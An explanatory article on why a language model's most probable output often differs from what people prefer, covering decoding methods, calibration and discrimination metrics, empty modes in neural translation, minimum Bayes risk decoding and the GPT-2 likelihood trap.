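# Why a language model's most probable output is often not the one people prefer, and what calibration does for choosing among samples

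## How a model assigns probability to text, and what calibration means

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude use these probabilities to write their answers one piece at a time. Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces gives the probability of a complete answer. A developer could use this number as a measure of quality, for example by drawing ten answers and keeping the most probable, or by grading an essay by the probability a model assigns to it. The more probable of two texts is often the better one, but the most probable text of all can be empty or a single word repeated over and over. Explaining this requires looking at how the probability is calculated, what the model learned in training, and what "better" means in a given test.

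### From tokens to whole texts

The pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. In a simplified example from *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the token after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08.

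Once "all" is in place, the model computes a fresh set of probabilities, and now "the" has 0.77. The probability of continuing with "all the" is the product, 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The chain rule of probability extends this to a text of any length:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = P(w_1)\,P(w_2 \mid w_1)\,P(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2) \cdots P(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it, including the prompt. A special token marks the end of the text and has a probability like any other token, so the probability of an empty answer is the probability that the model generates this token first.

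Multiplying hundreds of small probabilities is awkward, so people add their logarithms instead. The sum of the log-probabilities of a text's tokens is its sequence log-likelihood. It is always zero or negative, and values closer to zero mean the text is more probable. Using natural logarithms, "All the" has a log-likelihood of −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08.

Every extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number no greater than 1, so the log-likelihood, which is a sum over tokens, favours short texts. For example, a text of 10 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a log-likelihood of −6.9, while a text of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.6, has a log-likelihood of −10.2. The longer text is about 27 times less probable, even though each of its tokens is more probable. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens gives the length-normalised log-likelihood, which is higher for the longer text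 (−0.51) than for the shorter one (−0.69).

Perplexity expresses the same average on another scale:

$$\text{perplexity} = P(w_1, \dots, w_n)^{-1/n}$$

The short text has a perplexity of 2, as if the model chose between two equally likely tokens at each step, and the long one has a perplexity of 1.67. Perplexity falls as length-normalised log-likelihood rises, so both measures rank texts the same way. Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing perplexities between models that tokenise text differently, because *n* then counts different things.

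Dividing by length introduces its own bias, because any new token that is more predictable than the text's average so far raises that average. Suppose the 10-token text falls into a loop and gains ten more tokens at probability 0.95 each. Its average rises from −0.69 to −0.37, so it now scores higher than the 20-token text, even though the new tokens add nothing a reader would want. One compromise is to divide by the length raised to a power α, where α = 0 leaves the sum unchanged and α = 1 gives the plain average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.6 to 1.0 as the range for α. In *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021), re-ranking candidate translations and summaries by average instead of summed log-probability made results more stable and slightly better overall.

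### Ways of choosing a text

The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a separate decoding method picks one. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step. It always gives the same text for the same model and prompt, and on open-ended prompts that text tends to be generic and repetitive.

Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Temperature sampling divides the scores by a number, the temperature, before the softmax. In the textbook example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, where sampling is nearly greedy. Temperatures above 1 flatten the probabilities. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution one token at a time, which is different from sharpening the distribution over whole texts, as power sampling does.

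Sampling at temperature 1 reproduces the model's distribution exactly, including its long tail of bad tokens. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token text is almost certain to contain at least one. Everything after that token builds on the mistake. Many systems therefore also use top-p (or nucleus) sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9.

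Beam search builds several texts at once. At each step, it extends every text by every possible token, then keeps the few results with the highest log-likelihood. It works well when the input largely determines the output, as in translation, and poorly for open-ended writing.

Likelihood best-of-N draws N complete samples and keeps the one with the highest log-likelihood, either summed or length-normalised. Unlike beam search, which guides generation, it can only choose among finished samples.

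None of these methods is sure to find the mode, the complete text with the highest probability. A two-step example makes it clear why greedy decoding can miss it:

| First token | Its probability | Probability of its best continuation | Probability of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

Greedy decoding picks A, which has probability 0.6, over B, which has 0.4, and ends with a text of probability 0.18. The mode starts with B and is twice as probable, at 0.36. A beam search that keeps two partial texts at each step finds it. Likelihood best-of-N, which draws N samples and keeps the most probable, usually finds it too. Each sample has a 36% chance of being the mode, so four samples include it 83% of the time.

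That last result does not carry over to long texts. Aboulalaâ compares the situation to a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Over 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is all heads, but it turns up about once in 38,000 runs, and a typical run has around ten tails. Greedy decoding would produce the all-heads sequence every time, while the most probable of a hundred samples would almost certainly be a different sequence. So the "most likely" of N samples can be much less likely than the greedy text. The coin also suggests why the mode may read oddly. Ordinary text regularly includes mildly surprising words, and the mode has as few of them as possible.

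Finding a real model's true mode takes a lot of computation, but *Highest Likelihood Decoding* (2024) did it for three small models from the Pythia family, with no prompt and only 188 allowed tokens. Adding a token can never raise a text's probability, so the search could abandon any unfinished text that was already less probable than the best complete one. For texts of eight tokens, this cut the number of model runs from about 8 quadrillion to 4,792. The smallest model's most probable three-token text was "I have a", and its most probable seven-token text was "The, the, the, the" (the commas count as tokens). Its greedy output, "The two in the two in the two", was different but hardly better. Models this weak, with so few tokens to choose from, are poor evidence about current systems, but they confirm that greedy text and the mode can differ in practice, and that a mode can be sensible at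 three tokens and degenerate at seven.

### What training rewards

A base model is a model trained only to predict text. During training it processes passages that people wrote, and at each position the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.30, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty, which amounts to making the training text as probable as possible.

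This procedure takes no account of whether text is true or what readers want. If half the people who write about an event get its date wrong, one half is the correct probability for a model to give the wrong date. As Aboulalaâ puts it, high probability "means typical, not correct". Similarly, a good predictor gives dull writing probability in proportion to how much of it people produce.

A likely continuation of a prompt can be useless as a reply. In an example from an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This doesn't answer the request, but it is a quite reasonable prediction of what would follow such a line on a web page, since requests like that one probably often come in lists.

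Likelihood and preference are still related, since a fluent sentence on the right subject is both more probable than gibberish and better liked by readers. Where the two rankings differ, they differ mostly among passable texts, which are the ones a developer has to choose between. Further training can also change the probabilities. A preference-tuned model has learned to produce outputs that people or an automatic judge rate highly, so its probabilities no longer simply describe what people write.

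### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often things turn out true. For example, 70% of the answers it rates at 70% are right. A language model's text probabilities have to be converted into confidence that an answer is right before they can be judged this way. A correct explanation 200 tokens long may have a probability far below one in a billion because the model spreads its probability over countless wordings of the same explanation.

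Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, measured a model's confidence about simple facts, such as the country where a particular person died. They wrote one statement per candidate answer, computed each statement's sequence log-likelihood, and applied a softmax so that the candidates' shares added up to 1. They took the largest share as the model's confidence in its top answer. Other researchers ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, and this verbalised confidence may differ from the one computed from likelihoods.

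The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. Here is an invented case with 100 answers, where every answer in a bin happens to have the same confidence:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
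|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 50 | 0.90 | 43 | 0.86 | 0.04 |

$$\text{ECE} = 0.20 \times 0.10 + 0.30 \times 0.10 + 0.50 \times 0.04 = 0.07$$

The system is overconfident in every bin, by 7 percentage points on average. Kissling and colleagues, who used a variant with an equal number of answers in each bin, found overconfidence in most of the models they tested. In the OPT family, the error was 0.30 for the smallest model, which has 125 million parameters, and 0.15 for a model with 6.7 billion.

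ECE is easy to read but can be misleading. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that it changes with the number of bins, and that a system with uniformly high confidence can score well when most answers are right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a more basic problem, which is that a system can achieve an ECE of zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. In the table, 69 of the 100 answers are correct, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.69 would make calibration perfect but would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

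Discrimination is how well a score ranks better outputs above worse ones, whatever its absolute values. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) explains it as the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one. Ties count as half. A value of 1 means perfect ordering, and 0.5 is what random guessing would give. The system in the table scores 0.73, and the constant 0.69 scores 0.5.

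Suppose we correct the calibration by relabelling 0.50 as 0.40, 0.70 as 0.60 and 0.90 as 0.86. ECE falls to zero, but AUROC stays at 0.73 because the answers keep the same ranking, so selecting the most confident answer gives the same result as before. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), depends on both calibration and ranking. Lower is better, and the score is 0.186 for the original table, 0.180 after the relabelling and 0.214 for the constant.

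"Calibration" also has a second meaning. Some researchers in text generation say they are calibrating a model's likelihood when they train it to give better outputs higher likelihood than worse ones. These likelihoods don't have to match any observed frequency. In the terms above, this training aims at discrimination, and a model could rank outputs perfectly while its stated confidences were badly wrong.

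### How people's preferences become numbers

When "better" means correct, as it can for a sum or a factual question, a program can often check it. Judging a summary or a story requires asking people, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the main ways to do this. People can rate a single output, say from 1 to 5 or with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. More often they choose between two outputs for the same prompt. They may also indicate how strongly they prefer one, on a scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", though some studies use an even number of points to rule out ties. A pairwise choice only compares the two outputs, so the winner may still be wrong if the loser was worse.

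To turn choices into scores, researchers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It supposes that each output *y* has a hidden reward *r*, and that the probability of people preferring one output to another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Equal rewards give even odds. An output whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. A reward model is a network that computes *r* from a prompt and an output. It is trained on many human comparisons to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula. It can score outputs that no person has read, which makes it the obvious alternative to likelihood for picking the best of N samples.

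Real preferences break the formula's assumptions in several ways, though, which *Lecture 8*, on the website of Lambert's book, lists. They change while people are labelling, depend on how the question is worded, and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. They also have several dimensions, which a single reward reduces to one. A reward model therefore estimates what a certain group of people chose under certain conditions, and it learns their habits along with their judgement.

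Lambert lists verbosity among the known biases of preference data, along with flattery and certain kinds of formatting. Summed log-likelihood, by contrast, tends to favor short texts. If a study finds that people reject the output with the higher summed log-likelihood, it is worth comparing the lengths of the two outputs before drawing conclusions about their content.

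## Machine translation: when the most probable translation is empty

A neural translation model is a language model that takes the source sentence as its prompt and learns from sentences paired with human translations. The source sentence determines most of what the translation should mean, so one would expect the most probable translation to be a good one. For years, nearly every such system used beam search to look for the translation with the highest log-likelihood.

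In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) varied the beam width, the number of partial translations that beam search keeps at each step, for eight language pairs. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many words and short phrases an output shares with a human reference translation. Wider beams found translations with higher probability under the model, and BLEU scores rose at first. Beyond a certain width, which was 4 for Czech–English and about 30 for English–Romanian, the scores fell in almost every case, mainly because the translations became shorter. Normalising the model's scores for length raised the best BLEU score in five of the eight pairs, but quality still dropped once the beam grew beyond 30 to 50.

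A wider beam also produces more untranslated copies of the source, as Ott and colleagues found in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018). A copy starts with a word that is improbable in the target language, so a narrow beam drops it at once. A wider beam keeps it long enough to reach the rest of the copy, which is easy to predict. In English–French translation, copies made up 2.6% of outputs at width 1 and 3.5% at width 20.

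### The empty mode

Beam search of any width is an approximation, so these results did not show which translation was most probable. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found the most probable German translation under their model for each of 2,169 English sentences. They could not list every possible translation, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 20-token translations than there are atoms in the observable universe. They narrowed the search in the same way as the later work on small Pythia models.

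They first ran an ordinary beam search and used the log-likelihood of its result as the score to beat. Then they extended one partial translation as far as they could before going back to try alternatives, and dropped any partial translation that could no longer beat the best score so far. At every step they tried the end token first, because finding a good complete translation early lets the search discard more of the rest. When no partial translations were left to extend, the best translation found had to be the mode.

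| Method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only an end token. This was true of almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. A stronger model, which the same group had entered in a 2018 translation competition, still gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8% of the sentences. Beam search produced usable German because it usually failed to find the most probable translation, missing it 53.6% of the time even with a beam width of 100.

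Suppose a model gives the end token a probability of 0.0005 at the first position. The empty translation then has a log-likelihood of ln 0.0005, or about −7.6. A good translation of 30 tokens, with an average log-probability of −0.4 per token (a probability of about 0.67 each), has a log-likelihood of 30 × −0.4 = −12. The empty translation is therefore about 80 times as probable as the good one, although the model puts 99.95% of its probability on writing something. At the same average per token, the empty translation is more probable than any translation longer than 19 tokens.

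Real values are close to these. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) measured an average log-probability of −8.94 for the immediate end token in a German–English model and −0.40 per token for the human reference translation. At these averages, the empty output is more probable than the reference once the reference exceeds about 22 tokens. They traced part of the problem to label smoothing, which trains the model to give the correct token slightly less than full probability. Label smoothing lowered the reference's log-probability to −0.51 per token and raised the share of empty outputs from 43.0% to 52.5% in a beam search of width 512.

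The model gives an immediate end token a probability of about one in ten thousand, although the training data contained no empty translations. Shi and colleagues attributed this to the use of one end token for sentences of every length, which lets the probability learned at positions where sentences do end carry over to the first position, where they never do. When they gave each length its own end token, the log-probability of stopping at once fell from −9.41 to −30.7, and empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. The translations still had only 74% as many tokens as the references. Empty outputs are therefore partly a result of how the end token was designed, but the bias towards short texts is more general and also appears when sampled solutions to reasoning problems are ranked by summed log-likelihood.

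Stahlberg and Byrne saw the same pull when they excluded every translation shorter than a quarter of its source. Many of the new modes were only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source. Length normalisation brought the lengths back to normal, but exact search with it scored 36.4, below the 37.0 of plain beam search on the same sentences. Exact search did better than the beam, at 37.9, only when they fixed the length to that of the human reference, which a working system would not know. (These comparisons cover the roughly half of the test set on which the slower searches finished.)

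### A mode that holds almost none of the probability

Stahlberg and Byrne took the empty modes as evidence of a serious fault in the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attributed much of the problem to searching for the mode, which is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. They argued that the mode can hold so little of the total probability that its properties don't show what the rest of the distribution is like.

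Adding up the probabilities of all the different translations among 1,000 plain samples per source sentence shows how widely the probability was spread. For English and German news text, the samples covered between 6.9% and 9.1% of the total probability. For Nepali and Sinhala, where the models had little training data, they covered less than 1%. For 46.7% of the English–German test sentences, all 1,000 samples were different. The empty translation was rare. Depending on the language pair, it appeared among the 1,000 samples for between 2.8% and 33.3% of test sentences, and for those sentences it appeared 1.2 times on average.

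The samples also matched human translations in length and word use better than beam search did. But single random samples scored much lower on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a reference. For English–German, they averaged 20.5, compared with 34.9 for beam search. The best of 30 samples, which Eikema and Aziz picked by comparing each with the reference, reached 35.7. So the samples included good translations, and the problem was how to recognise them without a reference.

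The most probable translation, or mode, can be good even when its probability is low. If a thousand good translations shared the probability evenly, the mode would be as good as the rest. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees with Eikema and Aziz that one should judge a model by its whole distribution, but because low probability alone doesn't make a mode bad, the paper examines what does.

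### One meaning, many wordings

One cause is that the probability of a meaning is split among the different ways to word it. Suppose a sentence has ten good translations that differ only in wording, each with probability 0.06, and one bad translation with probability 0.10. The remaining 0.30 is spread over many rare texts. A random sample expresses the good meaning 60% of the time, but the bad translation is still the most probable output because each good wording has a probability of only 0.06.

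Likelihood best-of-N makes this worse as N grows, because it returns the bad text whenever that text is among the samples. This happens 10% of the time with one sample, 65% with ten and 96% with thirty.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the same effect in question answering. One multiple-choice question asks what a human should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model that can answer correctly will put much of its probability on "bathtub", which is not an option, leaving little for the rarer phrase "whirlpool bath". Similarly, when asked which North American country has the most people, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gave "Canada" the higher probability when the correct option was written as "U.S. of A."

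Their correction divides the probability of each answer after the question by its probability after a neutral lead-in such as "the answer is:":

$$\text{score}(y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{neutral lead-in})}$$

A rare phrase has a low probability both with and without the question, so its rarity largely cancels and the score reflects how much the question raised its probability. With the largest GPT-3 model, this score raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. Accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easy part of another science test, so competition between wordings is not the only reason raw probability is a poor guide. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition cannot change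 the chosen option if the total probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two.

If the most probable output (the mode) is bad in translation because probability is split among many acceptable translations, it should be better in tasks with few acceptable outputs. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compared translation with grammatical error correction, using the same neural architecture for both. In grammar correction, the mode held 40% of the probability on average. Beams wider than 10 always found it, and quality levelled off instead of falling as the beam widened. In translation, even a beam of 500 missed the mode for more than a fifth of the sentences in every language pair.

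Grammar correction mostly repeats its input, which makes each token easy to predict, so the task probably also suffers less from the penalty on length. To help with this problem, Stahlberg and colleagues also compared source sentences of similar length. They measured how much several human translations of each sentence differed, and found that the model spread its probability more thinly when the human translations differed more.

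### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

If good wordings lose because they compete separately, a selection method could let them support one another. Minimum Bayes risk decoding does this. It is a method from statistical decision theory that researchers had used in speech recognition and older translation systems, and Eikema and Aziz proposed running it on plain samples:

1. Draw N samples from the model.
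2. Choose a utility function *u(h, r)*, which scores a candidate *h* by how well it matches a reference *r*.
3. Score each candidate against every sample in turn, as if that sample were a human reference.
4. Average each candidate's scores and keep the candidate with the highest average.

$$\hat{y} = \underset{h \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}}{\arg\max}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u(h, y_j)$$

The model's probabilities do not appear in the formula, but they still count, since more probable texts turn up more often among the samples.

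In the example with ten good wordings, suppose the utility is 1 for identical texts, 0.8 for two different good wordings and 0 for any other pair. With many samples, each good wording averages about 0.49 (0.06 × 1 + 0.54 × 0.8). The bad text averages 0.10 because it matches only itself, so a good wording now scores highest. An empty translation would also score low, because it resembles none of the other samples.

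The method's choice depends on the utility. If the utility is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, each good wording scores 0.06, the bad text scores 0.10, and the method returns the bad text, which is the mode. Eikema and Aziz note that searching for the mode is the special case in which only a word-for-word match counts, which is not how people judge translations. If the utility instead measures whether two outputs reach the same final answer, the method becomes majority voting, as *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) proves. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows that several other recent methods are also special cases.

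With 30 samples and METEOR as the utility, Eikema and Aziz's method had an average METEOR score of 26.0 on the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, compared with 24.3 for beam search. On the German test sets, it scored 34.4, compared with 37.1 for beam search. Measuring the results with METEOR favours a method that also uses METEOR to select translations, so a fair test needed human judges.

### What professional translators thought

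In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) drew 1,000 samples per sentence and selected among them with several utilities. The most successful was BLEURT, a neural network trained on human ratings to score a translation against a reference. Its score can be high even when the wording differs from the reference. Nine professional translators then marked errors in the outputs, with 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. The table shows the average error points per sentence, where lower is better, and the average summed log-likelihood under the translation model.

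| Translation | English–German: log-likelihood | Error points | German–English: log-likelihood | Error points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 4 | −11.5 | 2.030 | −6.1 | 0.345 |
| Minimum Bayes risk, BLEU | −11.2 | 1.855 | −7.1 | 0.323 |
| Minimum Bayes risk, BLEURT v0.1 | −18.7 | 1.571 | −11.8 | 0.302 |
| Minimum Bayes risk, BLEURT v0.2 | −24.4 | 1.661 | −12.2 | 0.272 |
| Human translator | −38.0 | 0.388 | −23.0 | 0.447 |

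In both directions, the translators found fewer errors in the BLEURT selections than in the beam search output, though only the English–German differences were statistically significant. In English–German, the average log-likelihood of the selections from the newer version of BLEURT was 12.9 lower than that of the beam search output, which corresponds to being about 400,000 times less probable. Some of this gap may come from length, because beam search left out more of the source (18 major omissions, compared with 7).

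Word choice alone can produce a gap of this size. In one German sentence, an outbreak came "mit Ansage", an idiom meaning that people could see it coming. Beam search gave 'The outbreak came "with announcement"', with a log-likelihood of −2.82. A human translator wrote 'The outbreak occurred "predictably"', which is far better and just as short, but its log-likelihood was −18.1, making the literal version more than four million times as probable.

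These results do not show that low probability indicates quality. Among the German–English translations, the human one had the lowest log-likelihood and, because it contained critical mistakes, the most error points. Freitag and colleagues also tried picking the best sample with quality estimators that compare a translation with its source, without a reference translation. These picks had log-likelihoods of about −32, and the translators rated them 4.05 and 3.44 on a scale from 0 to 6, against 4.47 for beam search and 4.67 for BLEURT v0.2. Some picks were unrelated to the source. An estimator that scores each sample alone can rate an outlier highly, while minimum Bayes risk decoding gives an outlier a lower score because it differs from the other samples.

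The method takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 samples require a million BLEURT comparisons per sentence. When Freitag and colleagues shortened the list of samples, keeping a random subset gave better BLEURT scores than keeping the most probable ones. Using five samples as references, with all 1,000 still available as candidates, still gave a large improvement over beam search in English–German. The quality of the samples mattered more. With a model a quarter of the size, the translators rated minimum Bayes risk output 3.55 and beam search 4.31, so comparing samples does not help when too many of them are poor.

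### Whether a few bad outputs are to blame

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that researchers gave up on the mode too quickly. In their view, it fails because a few degenerate texts rank above outputs that are otherwise ranked well, and this can happen even when a model has learned its training distribution without error.

Suppose a sentence has 20 equally likely good translations, but a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of 10 equally likely junk outputs instead. Each good translation has probability (1 − ε)/20 and each junk output has ε/10, so junk becomes the most probable output only when ε exceeds one third. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely good abstracts and there are still 10 junk outputs, the threshold falls to about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ because each good abstract has so little probability. Even if only one training example in a trillion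 is junk, the most probable output of a model that matches the training distribution exactly is junk, although only about one in a trillion samples from it would be.

Sampling has the opposite weakness. If each word of a 100-word story has a one in ten chance of being misspelt, a typical sample contains about ten errors, while the most probable story contains none.

Exact searches by Yoshida and colleagues fit this account. The mode, or most probable output, was empty for 57.7% of sentences in a Chinese–English translation model and for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts in LLaMA-7B, a base model. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained further on instructions with full replies. Most of the prompts that gave LLaMA a non-empty mode asked for a single fact, so few wordings shared the probability. Empty modes were common for open-ended requests.

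To see past the empty translations, they then searched for the most probable translation of a fixed length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing, the empty translation scored −7.91. The best four-token translation was "Four people died", at −9.22, and the best twelve-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at −9.60. These translations were nearly always fluent and on topic when the length allowed a full sentence, but the search required so much computation that it was limited to 12 tokens.

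Yoshida and colleagues guided beam search for LLaMA-7B with a classifier that predicted whether the finished text would be acceptable. Human raters preferred the guided output for 55.0% of prompts and ordinary beam search for 30.5%. However, the researchers acknowledge that the classifier's labels came from a reward model, so the guidance added information about human preferences as well as removing junk.

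Their argument explains empty and copied outputs well, and Stahlberg and Byrne's gain from fixing the output at the right length supports it. It explains the translators' ratings less well. "With announcement" is an ordinary literal translation, not noise in the training data, so removing degenerate texts would still leave it ranked first, above a better translation.

### Instruction-following models

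Minimum Bayes risk decoding has since done well with chat models, where the range of good answers is even wider. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tested it on five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models already trained to follow instructions. They drew 30 answers per prompt at temperature 0.3. Their utility was Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter language model that rates an answer from 1 to 5 using another answer as a reference. They measured success on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge (here GPT-4o) compares each answer with one from GPT-4, with scores adjusted for length. A human study supported the automatic results.

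| Method | Average change in win rate against greedy decoding, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Beam search, width 10 | −0.5 |
| Longest of 30 | −3.5 |
| Best of 30 by Prometheus, without references | +1.7 |
| Minimum Bayes risk, word overlap (ROUGE) | +1.3 |
| Minimum Bayes risk, embedding similarity | −1.4 |
| Minimum Bayes risk, Prometheus | +3.6 |

Using beam search to find more probable answers made results slightly worse, as it had in translation. Using the same judge improved results about twice as much when it could compare each answer with the others. The gain was largest for writing tasks and smaller for coding and mathematics, and on the largest Llama 2 model it levelled off at around 20 samples.

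Comparing 30 answers with one another takes about 900 judgements per prompt. To avoid this work, Wu and colleagues used the scores to build pairs of better and worse answers and trained the models on these pairs. With greedy decoding, the trained models generally performed as well as the originals had with minimum Bayes risk decoding.

Minimum Bayes risk can also be combined with a reward model. Picking the best of N samples by reward alone can go wrong as N grows, because the search finds more answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, therefore added to each answer's reward a term for its average similarity to the other samples, with a weight tuned on separate prompts. The combination beat both reward alone and minimum Bayes risk alone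 in a wide range of settings, as judged by a stronger reward model rather than by people. The researchers also drew 128 answers to each prompt and measured each one's distance from the centre of the group. Answers further from the centre tended to have a lower average similarity to the others, but log-probability was only weakly related to distance.

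## GPT-2 continuations: human ratings rise with likelihood, then fall

A translation has to keep the meaning of its source, but a news story can continue in thousands of acceptable ways. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) measured how people's ratings of these continuations vary with the probability a model gives them. The study used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 is far weaker than current systems, but the study covered the whole range of likelihoods, while earlier work had mostly looked at the extremes.

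### The likelihood trap

Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-2 the first 20 words of web articles and had it continue each one for exactly 30 tokens. They picked 100 continuations with widely different log-likelihoods, and a pool of 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Because all the continuations had the same number of tokens, summed and length-normalised log-likelihood rank them identically. The bias towards short texts that produces empty translations therefore can't explain the result.

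Ratings generally rose with log-likelihood up to −58.09, an average of −1.94 per token, and fell at higher likelihoods. Zhang and colleagues named this fall the likelihood trap. One of their prompts is about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team that had won its first four games of 2015, and ends mid-sentence with "Quarterback Matt Ryan has the". The table shows three continuations of this prompt, with scores from the paper's shorter version, published under the same title (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021).

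| Log-likelihood | Average per token | Start of the continuation | Researchers' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −177 | −5.9 | "mental Tough O'Rourke Tough apology assessment" | Nonsense |
| −74 | −2.5 | "team afloat and looks closer to the 2010 Atlanta Falcons" | Reasonable |
| −14 | −0.5 | "team in the thick of the NFC South race" | Repetition |

The last continuation begins well but then copies the prompt's opening sentence word for word until the 30 tokens run out. GPT-2 assigned it about 10²⁶ times the probability of the reasonable one.

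The shape of the curve is more certain than the position of its peak. Each point averages only five continuations, and raters disagreed considerably about quality. When five raters judged the same pairs in a follow-up, their agreement was 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Ordinary sampling also rarely gets past the peak. Zhang and colleagues estimated that less than 0.5% of GPT-2's probability lies beyond −58. At a rate of 0.5%, choosing the most likely of 10 samples would return a continuation from beyond the peak about 5% of the time, rising to 39% with 100 samples and 99% with 1,000. The fall in ratings therefore mainly affects methods that search for extremely probable text, such as beam search, and matters much less when choosing among a handful of samples. This varies by prompt, however, and for some prompts nearly half the samples scored above −58.

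### Selective sampling

If ratings rise all the way to the peak, a method that favours likely texts but stops at the peak ought to do well. Zhang and colleagues built one, which they called selective sampling:

1. Draw a complete continuation *x* from the model by plain sampling.
2. Discard it if its log-likelihood is above a cutoff α, which they set at the peak of the rating curve.
3. Otherwise keep it with the probability below, where τ is a temperature between 0 and 1.

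$$P(\text{keep } x) = e^{(1/\tau - 1)(\log p(x) - \alpha)}$$

With τ = 0.9, the method keeps 81% of continuations that score −60, 17% of those at −74 and 1% of those at −100. Like power sampling, it sharpens the distribution over whole texts, but it removes the most probable texts.

The researchers compared selective sampling with temperature sampling, top-p sampling and top-k sampling, which draws each token from the *k* most probable ones. They tried five settings of each method on 48 prompts and collected more than 38,000 paired ratings of nearly 10,000 samples. Selective sampling consistently did worse than the three token-by-token methods. Of those three, top-p did best when variety was low, and all were about equal when it was high.

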